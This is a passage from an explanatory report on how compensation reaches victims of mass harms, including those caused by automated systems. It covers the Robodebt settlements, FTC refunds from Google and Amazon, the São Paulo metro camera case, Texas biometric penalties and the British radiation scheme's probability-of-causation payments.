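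The first settlement missed several groups. About 52,000 people had received a false debt but never paid any of it. The government cancelled their debts, but they got no share of the interest, although they may have spent months worrying or arguing with officials. People who had paid got their money back with interest, but nothing for the particular harm the debt had done them. Beach also reports many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and their families were not part of the class. An accounting system records payments, so a remedy based on it will repay money but leave most other harm uncompensated.

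### The second settlement and its registration form

The case reopened because a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen in 2021. The documents supported a new claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 to appeal against the first settlement. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), which the benefits agency sent to the class, explains that Knox and Mandell no longer considered the settlement fair given the new evidence.

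The government agreed in September 2025 to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Up to A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland described the settlement as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Justice Beach approved it in June 2026.

This time people had to register. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says notices went out by mail, email, text message or the government's online inbox, depending on how each person usually received letters. About 116,000 people had registered by the deadline in March 2026. The court also accepted people who registered by mid-May, and SBS put the total at about 125,000.

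| Payment | Amount | People | Application needed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of money collected | A$751 million | About 381,000 | No | From July 2020 |
| First settlement | A$112 million | Those who had paid | No | 2022 |
| Second settlement | Up to A$475 million | About 125,000 registered | Yes | From October 2026 |

Beach gives the registration rate as around 34.4%. That is almost four times the median claims rate in the FTC's study of 149 settlements, but about two-thirds of the class will still get nothing from the larger settlement. Comparing this settlement with the earlier repayment is unusually informative because the wrongdoer, the scheme and most of the victims were the same. However, several years had passed and some people may have decided that they had already been repaid, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the method of repayment.

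One objector warned that many victims were poor or marginalized and would not realize that they had to register, particularly as they hadn't needed to before. Justice Beach accepted that many class members probably struggle with any bureaucracy, but he thought registration was proper because the new settlement was more complicated.

Redress is more complicated for people with serious losses because the government's records cannot show who became ill or lost a home as a result of a false debt. These people can ask for an individual assessment, which may award up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, up to A$20,000 for certain other non-financial harm, and further sums for additional financial losses. Relatives who became mentally ill after a death to which a Robodebt contributed can also apply, but only through an individual assessment.

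The argument is much weaker for the fixed payments. Anyone who paid a debt based entirely on averaging can choose A$1,750 without giving evidence. People can also choose it if officials later recalculated their debt and the government had collected more than they owed. The government tells the administrator who belongs to these groups, so the registration form adds little information about them.

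The form limited how many people shared the money. Paying A$1,750 to all 381,000 people who had paid would have cost about A$667 million, far more than the fund. But an automatic payment of A$500 each would have cost about A$190 million, leaving nearly A$250 million for people who applied for more. Those applicants might have received less than their full assessed losses, but everyone whose money the government had taken would have received something.

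People who had a false debt but paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show it caused them some loss. The same applies to people who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected. Those who answered the first letter with their real income, and whose debt was then calculated from that information, get nothing. Five objectors complained about this exclusion, but the judge considered it fair because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against this group. People in the group had still received a letter generated by the scheme and had to deal with it.

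Any compensation money left over goes back to the government. This is called reversion, and it saved Comcast most of its announced settlement. If all 125,000 people took the A$1,750, they would receive about A$219 million, less than half of the fund. The amount returned may still be small, because the court heard that individual claims would probably use most of the money and be paid at close to full value.

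### What individual assessment costs

The administrator, the victims' law firm Gordon Legal, expects to spend about A$56.9 million, or roughly A$455 for each person who registered. The government pays this separately, so it doesn't reduce anyone's compensation. But the cost per person is high compared with the fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 that many people will choose.

Another A$35 million of the compensation fund goes to Omni Bridgeway, a company that paid for the appeal in return for a share of the proceeds. It had asked for A$71.25 million after investing about A$5.9 million. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company has appealed over the payout. The first settlement did not involve a funder.

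Individual assessment is also slow. In June 2026 the court expected the administrator to finish these payments by the end of July 2028. By October, Services Australia said the payments would start in mid-2028. Some people the scheme pursued in 2016 will therefore wait twelve years. Fixed payments should all arrive by March 2027.

A payment to someone on benefits can reduce those benefits if the rules count it as income. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes planned legislation to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests. Without the exemption, the government could have taken back some of the money through the same benefits system that caused the harm.

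### FTC refunds and Google Play

The FTC also sends refunds automatically when it has suitable records. Its 2019 report on class actions cites figures from the agency's refund programs, in which people cashed about 67% of the checks mailed automatically, but only 5% to 20% filed a claim when one was required. The claim requirement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the FTC tends to ask for claims when its customer data are poor, and poor data also make people harder to reach.

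Google's $700 million settlement with the US states, announced in December 2023, applied the same approach to very small losses. The states alleged that Google had blocked competition to its Play app store, which let it overcharge for apps and in-app purchases. The settlement set aside $630 million for consumers. Most would receive money through a PayPal or Venmo account matching the email address or phone number they used for Google Play. Each eligible person would get at least $2, and more if they had spent more.

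Hardly anyone would fill out a form for $2, and checking the form could cost more than the payment. Google's sales records also offered a reasonable way to divide the money. Someone who had spent ten times as much as another customer had probably lost about ten times as much, even though nobody could say exactly what each app would have cost in a more competitive market.

### Amazon Prime: from claims to automatic refunds

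The FTC's settlement with Amazon used both methods for customers of the same company. The agency accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership program, without their consent and making it hard to cancel. The case was about web page design, not AI. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting that it had broken the law.

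Amazon knew who had joined Prime and through which web page, but it could not know who had joined by mistake. The settlement instead relied on how often someone had used Prime benefits such as its video service. A person who paid for a year and used Prime twice probably hadn't wanted it. The table combines the rules reported by AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200* with those on the FTC's refund page.

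| Round | Prime benefits used in a 12-month period | How customers got paid | Maximum refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2025 | No more than 3 | Automatically | $51 |
| January to July 2026 | Fewer than 10 | By filing a claim | $51 |
| October 2026 to April 2027 | No more than 20 | Automatically | $200 in total |

In the first round, Amazon emailed people an offer of payment through PayPal or Venmo. If they ignored it, a check went to the default shipping address on their Prime account, according to Matthews (2025) in *The Washington Times*. The check matters because many people delete unexpected emails about money, as the FTC's inbox experiment suggested.

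The FTC reports that Amazon had issued more than $845 million by September 2026. Nobody could receive more than $51 at that stage, so Amazon must have issued payments to at least 16.5 million people, unless the total counts some replacement payments twice. That is nearly half of the estimated 35 million affected customers. Some of the payments may have expired before anyone accepted them.

The FTC has not published separate results for the automatic group and the claimants, and the available figures allow only a rough guess. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* reports that the claims process was for more than 30 million people. If the other 5 million or fewer made up the automatic group, they received at most $255 million. The remaining $590 million would then have gone to at least 11.5 million claimants, more than a third of those eligible to claim.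 That share would be far above the FTC's median of 9%. It is possible because Amazon had good contact details, but the two group sizes come from separate estimates that may be inconsistent.

Even if the claims process did this well, it left out millions of people. Fortune's *Amazon Prime settlement* (2025) describes the original plan, under which Amazon would have had to make more automatic payments if the total stayed below $1 billion. On September 17, 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a revised court order that ended the claims process. The order covers people who had used Prime too often to qualify before and people who could have filed a claim but did not.

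With the higher limit on use, refunds will reach more victims but also more people who joined on purpose. Someone who ordered 18 packages with free delivery may have been happy with Prime. A person Amazon enrolled by mistake will still get nothing if they then watched a lot of its films. As in the Ally case, the cut-off determines whether refunding willing members or missing victims is the more common mistake.

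The revised order also covers payments that nobody accepts. If customers have not accepted enough money by February 2027, those who already took a refund will get up to $149 more (Lake, *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*). Amazon therefore can't save money by sending payments that people overlook, at least until the accepted total reaches the required threshold. Measuring the amount accepted is better than measuring the amount issued, because checks expire after 60 days and an uncashed one compensates nobody.

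### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Repayment can be very difficult even when a government has a file on every victim. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. It often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small error, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. Software helped choose whom to investigate, including a risk model that used Dutch nationality as a factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

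The Dutch government had promised €30,000 to every parent it recognized as a victim of the childcare benefits scandal. Parents had to apply, and officials had to decide whether each one qualified, which slowed what should have been a quick payment. More than 60,000 applied, including many whom the tax authority had treated correctly, since such a large flat sum gives people with doubtful cases a good reason to try. Parents who had lost more than €30,000 then needed a second assessment of their actual losses, and many waited years for it. The program's expected cost grew from about €500 million to several billion euros.

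The Dutch files were harder to use than the Australian ones because the authority's mistakes varied from case to case. Robodebt used one unlawful method, so the government could search for every debt based on it and return the money. In the Netherlands, some demands for repayment were justified, some were far too harsh and others followed from unfair suspicion. An official had to read each file to tell them apart, and documents that the parent had sent in might be missing.

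The losses also differed in kind. Robodebt victims had usually lost a recorded sum, averaging about A$2,000, while a Dutch parent might have lost a home, a job or a marriage after years of debt. The second Robodebt settlement raised the same difficulty because it had to cover illness and distress as well as lost money.

### Records, a payment route and a simple measure of loss

Automatic payment needs a record that connects a particular person to the harmful conduct. Robodebt's files recorded how officials had calculated each debt, and Amazon's showed which web page each member had used to sign up. A customer list is not enough, as the Siri case showed, because it doesn't identify whose device started recording by accident.

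Someone independent must also be able to check the wrongdoer's records, because the wrongdoer saves money on every victim it leaves out. Amazon, for example, must pay for an independent supervisor to monitor its refunds.

The payer also needs a way to reach people that still works years later. A benefits agency or online shop often has one, because it already sends people money or goods. An employer that rejected an applicant through an automated system may have only an old email address. If the payer sends money electronically first and then mails checks to those who don't respond, one outdated contact detail is less likely to keep someone from getting a refund.

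The last requirement is a measure of loss that a computer can apply to everyone. It can be exact, like the sum taken from a Robodebt victim, or approximate, like a customer's spending on Google Play. Instacart's price tests probably meet the other two requirements, since the company has its customers' orders and a way to refund them, but measuring the loss requires choosing the right price for a box of eggs. A regulator could choose the lowest price in each test and order Instacart to refund whatever each shopper paid above it. Some shoppers would get slightly more than they had lost by a stricter measure, but none would have to prove anything.

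## São Paulo metro cameras and Texas biometrics: penalties that need no named victim

The Robodebt and Amazon refunds relied on records of who had paid what. In the São Paulo metro, cameras on advertising screens analyzed passengers' faces, and nobody had a list of the people filmed. Brazilian courts still ordered the operator to pay damages into a public fund. Texas has collected far larger sums from Meta and Google by suing for penalties that go to the state. Neither approach requires a search for victims, but somebody still has to decide how to use the money.

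### The cameras on Line 4

ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the metro, installed screens it called "digital interactive doors" in seven stations. Cameras detected the faces of people nearby, and software estimated their gender, age group and emotions and measured how long they looked at the advertisements. Nobody told the passengers about this. The consumer group Idec sued in 2018. Before ViaQuatro had filed its defense, a judge ordered the company to switch off the cameras within 48 hours or pay R$50,000 a day.

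ViaQuatro argued that its software detected faces and sorted them into categories to produce statistics, but did not recognize them or store images. Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição, a trial judge under the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021), rejected this defense. She held that ViaQuatro had to prove it stored nothing, and it had never asked for an expert examination of the equipment in the stations. Even if its account was true, it had used people's faces for profit without their knowledge or consent. She thought that even detecting a face without identifying the person came close to collecting biometric data, which Brazil's data protection law treats as sensitive.

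Three men lost a separate lawsuit against ViaQuatro. The company wanted to reuse an expert report from that case, but Conceição refused, mainly because Idec had been given no chance to question the expert. She added that the expert had tested identical equipment, not the metro's own. Her approach to the burden of proof matters for unidentifiable victims because a passenger can hardly prove what a camera did with an image, and a company would otherwise benefit from keeping no records.

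### Rights that belong to nobody in particular

Article 81 of Brazil's consumer code, discussed by Carneiro Filho, in *Estrutura, funcionamento e evolução do Fundo de Defesa dos Direitos Difusos*, divides group claims into three types:

- **Diffuse rights** belong to people whom nobody can determine and who are linked only by circumstances. Nobody can divide these rights into individual shares. Clean air is the usual example.
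- **Collective rights** are also indivisible, but they belong to a group whose members have a legal relationship with each other or with the other side, such as the students of one school.
- **Homogeneous individual rights** are ordinary personal claims with a common origin, such as refunds for the same overcharge.

Not every diffuse harm therefore violates a diffuse right. Taking two dollars from each of a million phone customers is a diffuse harm, but the Brazilian code gives each customer an individual claim. Diffuse rights, the code's first category, fit harm to shared goods much better. For example, passengers share an interest in walking through a station without an advertiser reading their expressions, and switching off the cameras protects all of them at once.

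Idec also asked for compensation for individual passengers. Conceição refused because Idec had offered no evidence of their losses or of what ViaQuatro had earned from the images. Damages for harm to the public, which Brazilian law calls collective moral damages, don't require such evidence. They follow from the illegal conduct itself if it is more serious than society should tolerate.

### R$100 million, R$100,000 or R$500,000

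Idec had asked for at least R$100 million in collective damages, based on the average number of passengers, the ticket price and the company's revenue. Conceição found this basis reasonable but the amount far too high. Nobody had shown that ViaQuatro had shared the images or stored them permanently, and she worried that such a large payment could lead to worse service or higher fares. She awarded R$100,000 (about $19,000).

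Both sides appealed, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). In May 2023 the appeals court raised the award to R$500,000, about $100,000 (Idec, 2023). ViaQuatro could still appeal at that point. If the cameras scanned a million different people, the higher award comes to 50 centavos per person, about ten US cents.

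The gap between these figures shows how hard it is to put a price on harm to a shared good. Conceição noted that the law gives no specific criteria for setting the amount. She wrote that the amount should discourage ViaQuatro and others from repeating the conduct, but she had no evidence of what ViaQuatro had earned from the cameras, so she couldn't know whether R$100,000 was more than the profit.

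Her ban on the practice probably helped passengers more than the damages did. ViaQuatro may not collect images, sounds or other personal data through the screens without prior consent. Getting consent from everyone who walks past a screen is close to impossible, so the ban should protect future passengers even if they have never heard of the case.

Civil society organizations brought a similar case against São Paulo's state-owned metro company in 2022. They asked for at least R$42 million (about $8.5 million) and won an early decision against the data collection, according to Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022). Damages are harder to justify against a public operator, because taxpayers or passengers may pay for the violation of their own rights.

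### Brazil's fund and the money it could not spend

ViaQuatro's damages are payable to the federal Fund for the Defense of Diffuse Rights, which Brazil created in 1985. The fund also receives fines for breaches of competition law, among other income. Sader's *Modernização da infraestrutura de conhecimento e da difusão de informações* lists the ten members of the fund's council. Six represent ministries and other government bodies, one represents federal prosecutors and three come from civil society groups. The fund supports projects on the environment, consumer protection, competition, cultural heritage and other shared rights.

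Under the law, the money should restore what the wrongdoer damaged. This is easy to imagine for a polluted river, but nobody can restore the privacy of people who walked past a camera in 2018. The closest equivalent might be paying engineers to inspect cameras in other stations. The fund's rules also allow spending on education and on modernizing public agencies, so there are many legitimate ways to spend an award like ViaQuatro's.

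For years the government held back most of the fund's income. ConJur's *Governo usa bilhões do Fundo de Direitos Difusos para fazer caixa* reported in 2017 that the annual budget set how much the council could use, and that most of the money never reached its account. In *O Fundo Federal de Defesa dos Direitos Difusos*, Vitorelli and Oliveira concluded from the fund's accounts that the government was keeping the money to improve its budget surplus.

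According to the regional appeals court TRF3, a federal court in Campinas ordered the government to stop withholding the fund's money and to budget all of it for its legal purpose, starting with the 2019 budget. In 2019 the justice minister announced that about R$714 million was available, more than in the previous five years combined. Jornal do Tocantins' *Moro anuncia aumento de fundo que beneficiará bens públicos* reports that the money would help restore historic churches and theaters. The court order may have contributed to the increase, but the CNMP, the national council that oversees prosecutors, found that money from labor cases continued to accumulate unspent from 2019 to 2021.

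CFDD's *Ata da 285ª Reunião Ordinária* (2025), the minutes of a May 2025 council meeting, shows that the problem persisted. The fund's approved budget for the year was R$616 million, of which R$139 million was in a contingency reserve. The government had released only a small fraction of the remaining R$477 million, enough for existing commitments. The council still approved new projects so that they would be ready if more money arrived. These included wildfire prevention, research on early education in rural settlements, and a prize for work on the environment, Indigenous peoples and journalism. None of the projects at that meeting was specifically about privacy or face recognition.

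Prosecutors often directed money from out-of-court agreements to recipients other than the fund, such as public bodies and charities. TCU's *Acórdão 1955 de 2023 Plenário* (2023), a ruling by Brazil's federal audit court, examined 394 agreements involving compensation or fines and found that this happened in 240 of them. The sample was not random, so the true share may differ. The court ruled that the money must go to the fund unless a specific law provides otherwise.

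The ruling improves public control over the money but may delay its use. The CNMP argued that the fund was ineffective, especially for workers, because its council had no projects to repair harm to labor rights. When prosecutors choose the recipients, the money gets spent, but this has the same weakness as cy pres, since the people who negotiate a settlement also choose who benefits.

### Texas and the two largest settlements

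A Texas law from 2009 requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing their face geometry or voiceprints for a commercial purpose. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so no one has to define a class or notify its members.

In February 2022 Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta under the law over a Facebook feature that scanned faces in uploaded photographs and suggested names for them. Meta had announced three months earlier that it would shut the system down. In July 2024 it agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years, without admitting wrongdoing. The amount was negotiated rather than calculated per violation, since even one violation for each of 10 million people would have carried a maximum penalty of $250 billion.

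Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle several complaints. Paxton had accused the company of tracking people's locations after they had tried to prevent it, collecting data during "Incognito" browsing, and recording faces and voices through products such as Google Photos and Google Assistant. Google admitted nothing and said it had changed the relevant policies long before. The companies' payments total almost $2.8 billion.

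Neither settlement created a claims process for Texans. Private law firms that worked on the Meta case took a share as their fee. A limited amount of the penalties that the attorney general recovers can support legal aid for the poor, but most of the money goes into the state's general revenue, which the legislature can spend on roads, schools or tax cuts. Judge Eagles kept the unclaimed Dish money out of the federal treasury to avoid a similar result.

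Facebook's earlier settlement in Illinois is an unusually close comparison because it concerned the same feature and a similar law. The main difference is that Illinois lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million there, or about $52 per resident, which is close to the Texas settlement's figure of about $45. Claimants in Illinois could get more than $300 each, but the 78% of the class who didn't claim got no payment, and neither did Texans.

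### What the states got for location tracking

Several states also sued or investigated Google over location tracking, the subject of the $62 million class settlement paid to nonprofits. The table leaves out Texas because its settlement does not separate the location claims from the others. The last column shows each payment divided by the approximate population.

| Government | Agreed | Payment | Per resident |
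|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | October 2022 | $85 million | $11.50 |
| 40 states together | November 2022 | $391.5 million | Less than $2 |
| Indiana | December 2022 | $20 million | $3 |
| District of Columbia | December 2022 | $9.5 million | $14 |
| Washington State | May 2023 | $39.9 million | $5 |
| California | September 2023 | $93 million | $2.40 |
| Total | | $638.9 million | About $2.20 |

Together, these governments obtained more than ten times as much as the class. The difference is slightly smaller per person, since the class fund came to 25 cents per member.

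Legal differences explain part of the gap. State consumer protection laws punish misleading statements, and an attorney general can usually seek a penalty for each violation without showing that anyone lost money. The class relied on invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment, and its lawyers would have had to persuade a court that 247.7 million people had comparable claims. An attorney general can also demand documents before filing a lawsuit, whereas private lawyers usually can't get them until they survive a motion to dismiss.

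The cases also differed in scope. The class included only people whose Location History setting was off, while the states complained more broadly about how Google explained its location settings. Most of the states had settled before the class did, so Google had already paid for much of the same conduct and promised changes. So the comparison can't show that a state would always get ten times as much as a class for an identical claim.

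The 40 states that negotiated together got less per resident than any government that acted alone. Arizona, which sued in 2020 and was preparing for trial, got several times as much. This may be because Google had more to fear from a trial, but large states may also get less per resident because settlements don't grow in proportion to population.

### Paying the victims of other offenders

Texas could have done more for victims without finding the people in Facebook's photographs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency behind the Ally case, runs a Civil Penalty Fund that uses one company's penalty to pay people harmed by another. Congress created it in 2010, and it works as follows:

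1. A company that breaks federal consumer finance law pays a penalty into the fund.
2. The bureau looks for people harmed in any of its penalty cases who have not received full compensation and are unlikely to get it from the company responsible.
3. It pays them from the common pool, whichever company the money came from.
4. If it can't locate victims or paying them is impractical, it may use money for consumer education.

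The fund's largest payout began in December 2024. Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com had charged illegal advance fees for credit repair, and the companies behind them went bankrupt and could not pay the $2.7 billion judgment against them. The bureau announced that it would send $1.8 billion to 4.3 million of their customers, an average of about $420 each, without requiring them to file claims. The payout depended on penalties from solvent offenders, including $1.7 billion that the bank Wells Fargo had agreed to pay two years earlier.

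A similar fund for AI harms could be useful because it could use penalties from cases without identifiable victims to compensate known victims of offenders who can't pay. Suppose the owner of a face-scanning billboard pays a $10 million penalty, and a tenant-scoring company goes bankrupt after wrongly rejecting 20,000 people whose names are in its files. The fund could pay each of those tenants $500. The people scanned by the billboard would get nothing, but its owner would pay the same as if they had come forward.

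The American fund covers only violations of consumer finance law that have led to a penalty, so a person harmed by a company the bureau never pursued has no claim on the fund. Payments still require a list of victims, so the fund moves money away from cases that lack a list and does not solve the problem of making one.

### Germany's power to take the profit

Conceição didn't know how much ViaQuatro had earned from its cameras, but in some German cases the wrongdoer's profit determines the payment. Since 2004, consumer groups and certain other organizations have been able to sue a company that profits from unfair practices at the expense of many customers. A company that loses must hand over the profit to the federal budget, minus what it has already paid victims for the same violation.

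Suppose an app uses a deceptive design to take €5 from each of a million users. If 2% of them claim refunds, the company pays €100,000 and keeps €4.9 million. Under the German rule, a court could take the €4.9 million without identifying any of the other 980,000 users.

The rule has produced little money. A consumer group had to pay the costs if it lost and got no share of the profit if it won. It also had to prove that the company had acted intentionally and calculate how much of the company's profit came from the violation. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court blocked a group from using a commercial funder in return for part of the proceeds. Later reforms allowed such funding with official approval and extended the rule to gross negligence, but still gave the groups no reward for winning.

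Competition law has a way to avoid this calculation. Since 2023 German authorities have been able to presume that a violation earned a company at least 1% of its domestic sales of the products concerned. In February 2026 the Federal Cartel Office ordered Amazon to give up about €59 million in profits over its controls on the prices that other sellers charged on its site. Amazon disputes the decision. A similar presumption would suit AI systems such as Instacart's pricing tool, where it is hard to tell how much of the revenue came from the unfair part.

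Taking the profit is a weak deterrent unless the authorities catch nearly every violation. If a practice earns €5 million and the company has a one in four chance of having to hand that over, the company still keeps €3.75 million on average. The payment would have to be €20 million to remove the expected gain. Taking the profit also doesn't work when the wrongdoer made none, as with a public office that uses biased software.

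### Unclaimed money in the European Union

EU law does not settle what happens to unclaimed money when consumers win a collective action. The Representative Actions Directive, adopted in 2020, requires member states to let approved organizations seek compensation for consumers. It lets states make rules on money that nobody collects in time, but does not require them to stop that money from going back to the defendant.

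Germany chose to return the unclaimed money to the company. The same 2023 package of laws made it easier to take away profits from unfair practices, so a consumer group could in principle sue for the profits that remain after a compensation case. But the group would have to prove more than in the first case and take a new financial risk to recover money that would go to the federal budget. Sending the unclaimed money directly to a public fund would be much simpler.

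### Does it matter that victims get nothing?

A penalty paid only to the state does not compensate victims, which is hard to defend when the company can identify them and owes each a worthwhile amount. Texans whose faces Facebook scanned could reasonably object that people in Illinois with the same complaint received checks. Many Texans had Facebook accounts, so the state could have used part of the $1.4 billion for automatic payments or a claims process.

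The reply that the defendant still pays is stronger when victims could not realistically have been compensated. No court could have found ViaQuatro's passengers, and 50 centavos each would have made no real difference to them, so the only alternative to a payment to the public was no payment at all. A penalty also stays the same no matter how few people would have claimed compensation.

Governments can seek both penalties and compensation. The Amazon Prime settlement included a penalty and refunds, and Google paid both the states and the location class. The main danger is that one payment leaves too little money for the other, especially when the company is as short of money as Clearview. A rule that pays victims before the treasury would prevent this when the victims are known.

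When an AI system has damaged only a shared good, such as trust in elections, there may be no individual victims for a penalty to deprive of compensation. It then matters more whether the public benefits from the money. Texas can legally spend its settlements on anything, while Brazil must spend its fund on shared rights. But if a government refuses to release the money, the result is much the same as if it had been free to keep it.

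### Dependence on political will

These designs also depend on somebody deciding to sue. Texans could not sue under their state's biometric law themselves, and almost 13 years passed before an attorney general used it in court. Illinois residents sued Facebook over the same feature in 2015 and had won their settlement by the time Paxton filed his case.

An elected attorney general has an incentive to pursue famous companies because a victory brings publicity and a large payment. A small firm that sells biased tenant scores to local landlords is a less attractive target, although it may do more harm to each victim. Priorities can also reverse after an election. In 2025, under new leadership, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped about twenty lawsuits and cut a penalty against the money transfer company Wise from about $2 million to about $45,000. Each penalty the bureau abandons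 leaves less money in its Civil Penalty Fund for the victims of insolvent companies.

Brazil reduces this risk at the start of a case by allowing consumer groups, public defenders and prosecutors to sue over diffuse rights, so Idec did not need the government's permission to sue ViaQuatro. But the government still controls how much of the resulting money the fund can spend. In the United States, the bureau can make payments from its fund without annual approval from Congress, but only the bureau's own enforcement brings money in. A fund for AI harms could combine the strengths of both systems if several independent bodies could sue and the law required the fund to spend the proceeds within a fixed period.

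## The British radiation scheme: paying by the probability of causation

Damages paid to the public, like those in São Paulo, may be enough when each passenger has lost almost nothing. They do little for someone with a serious illness that an AI system may or may not have caused. Nuclear workers with cancer face the same uncertainty about its cause. According to the National Research Council's *Expanding RECA Eligibility* (2005), no symptom or marker can show that radiation caused a particular cancer. Since 1982, a British scheme has paid these workers according to the probability that radiation at work caused their cancer.

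### Why the usual rule pays nobody

Suppose an AI system has ten million users. Doctors would expect 100 injuries of a certain kind among them in a year, but they record 130. If nothing else explains the increase, the system caused 30 of the injuries. The CDC's *Calculating Probability of Causation (PC)*, which describes the method for American nuclear workers, gives the probability of causation as the added risk divided by the sum of the baseline risk and the added risk. In this example, the chance that the system caused any one person's injury is 30 / (100 + 30), or 23%.

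Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, meaning with a probability above 50%. None of the 130 people can show that, so the company pays nothing for the 30 injuries it caused. It would still pay nothing if it had caused 90, because 90 out of 190 is 47%. If it had caused 110, the probability would be 52%, and the company could owe damages to all 210 people, including 100 whom it never harmed. A company whose product less than doubles the risk therefore has little legal reason to make it safer.

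Proportional payment removes this jump. If each injury is worth $100,000, each of the 130 people gets about $23,077, and the company pays $3 million, exactly the value of 30 injuries. As with proportional refunds to overcharged borrowers, the drawback is that the 30 real victims get less than a quarter of their loss, and 77% of the money goes to people the system did not injure.

Better evidence about individuals changes who gets the money but not the total. If records prove that the system injured ten particular people, they should get $100,000 each. The other 120 people then include 20 victims, so each person's probability of being a victim falls to 17%, and they share the remaining $2 million.

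### How the British scheme works

In the late 1970s, families of dead workers sued the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) with help from their trade unions. *The Compensation Scheme for Radiation Linked Diseases (CSRLD)* (2026), an update from Prospect, one of the unions, reports that some cases lasted more than five years and that both sides spent heavily on lawyers and experts. The company and the unions agreed that scientists understood the link between radiation and cancer well enough to estimate the probability that radiation had caused each worker's cancer. They set up the scheme in November 1982, and most large nuclear employers later joined.

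A claim goes through these steps:

1. The worker, or the family of a worker who has died, files a claim, usually through the union and at no cost.
2. The employer provides the worker's radiation record and the union checks it. If they disagree, the claimant can turn to an independent panel or a court.
3. Specialists calculate the probability of causation from the dose and the type of cancer, and resolve doubts in the worker's favor.
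4. The scheme estimates what a court would award for the same illness, including lost earnings, pain and support for dependent children.
5. The worker receives all of that sum, part of it or nothing, depending on the probability.

Elliott notes in *Occupational Harm Attributed to Ionizing Radiation Exposure* that the scheme is voluntary and that claimants can still sue unless they have taken an award. Employers do not have to admit liability. Workers who never joined a union cannot use the scheme and must pay for their own lawyers.

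Partial payments begin at a 20% probability of causation and rise at 30% and 40%. The table applies three rules to an illness for which a court would award £100,000.

| Probability of causation | More likely than not | British scheme | Exact proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | £0 | £0 | £15,000 |
| 23% | £0 | £25,000 | £23,000 |
| 35% | £0 | £50,000 | £35,000 |
| 45% | £0 | £75,000 | £45,000 |
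| 60% | £100,000 | £100,000 | £60,000 |

Under the British bands, the company in the example with 130 injuries would pay the value of 32.5 injuries, close to the 30 it caused. But the teenagers in the first section's video app example would receive nothing, because their probability of causation was one in six, below the 20% threshold. A worker reaches 20% only if radiation has raised the risk by at least a quarter. This threshold keeps out many small claims, but it also means a company pays nothing when its product slightly raises a common risk for millions of people.

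Britain's partial payments are unusual. *Methods for estimating the probability of cancer from occupational radiation exposure* (1996), a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, found that existing schemes generally paid only if work was more likely than not to have caused the cancer. Germany still applies a similar test, according to *ProZES*, a paper on the software that German experts use to calculate this probability.

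### Claims, payments and cost

By early 2023 the scheme had received 1,823 claims and paid 202 of them, or 11%. These payments totalled about £8.9 million, an average of £44,000 per successful claim and roughly £220,000 a year for the whole industry, not counting the cost of running the scheme. The average had hardly changed since the end of 1997, when 75 awards had totalled just over £3.25 million, or about £43,000 each, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1998).

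The success rate is low partly because cancer is common and most workers receive small doses of radiation. The IAEA guide cites an estimate that more than 98% of cancers have causes other than radiation. Rejected claimants at least learn that their cancer probably had another cause without paying for a lawsuit. Prospect calls the scheme quicker and less traumatic than going to court, but gives no typical waiting time.

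The scheme can also correct past decisions when the science changes, which is much harder to do with a court judgment. After one revision of its method, it reviewed old claims and paid more in five cases from before 1991.

### What the probability leaves out

In 1984 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences objected to the phrase "probability of causation". It preferred "assigned share", according to *Ethical thinking in occupational and environmental medicine*, because the figures are "truly properties of the group to which a person belongs". The result therefore depends on which group the experts choose. The National Research Council calculated that for someone exposed to radioactive iodine as a newborn, the probability of causation for thyroid cancer reaches 50% at a dose of 0.15 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. For someone exposed at the age of ten, it reaches 50% at 0.35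 gray. If the experts ignored age, the scheme would underpay the person exposed as a newborn and overpay the other.

The simple formula also counts only the net increase in injuries, which is a serious weakness when it is applied to AI. Suppose 100 injuries are expected, and a chatbot prevents 20 of them by persuading people to get help but causes 50 others. Doctors would record 130 injuries. The formula gives each injured person a 23% chance (30 out of 130) of having been injured by the chatbot, but the true figure is 38% (50 out of 130). The company should pay for all 50 injuries, just as a surgeon who negligently injures one patient cannot offset that injury against the lives the hospital saved.

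The formula also goes wrong if a system makes people ill sooner. If an app makes someone ill at 20 who would otherwise have become ill at 40, that person loses twenty healthy years, but the number of lifetime cases does not rise.

Scientists are also unsure about the doses. The National Research Council estimated that fallout from nuclear tests gave the thyroid of a man born in Custer County, Idaho, at the start of 1952 a dose of 0.61 gray, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 8.4. The American program for nuclear weapons workers resolves such doubts strongly in the claimant's favor. It calculates a range of possible probabilities of causation for each worker and pays if the 99th percentile, near the top of the range, reaches 50%. Elliott reports that successful claimants received a flat $150,000. A worker whose most likely probability is well below 50% can therefore get the full sum, while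 one whose 99th-percentile value is just under 50% gets nothing.

### When the maker is unknown: market-share liability

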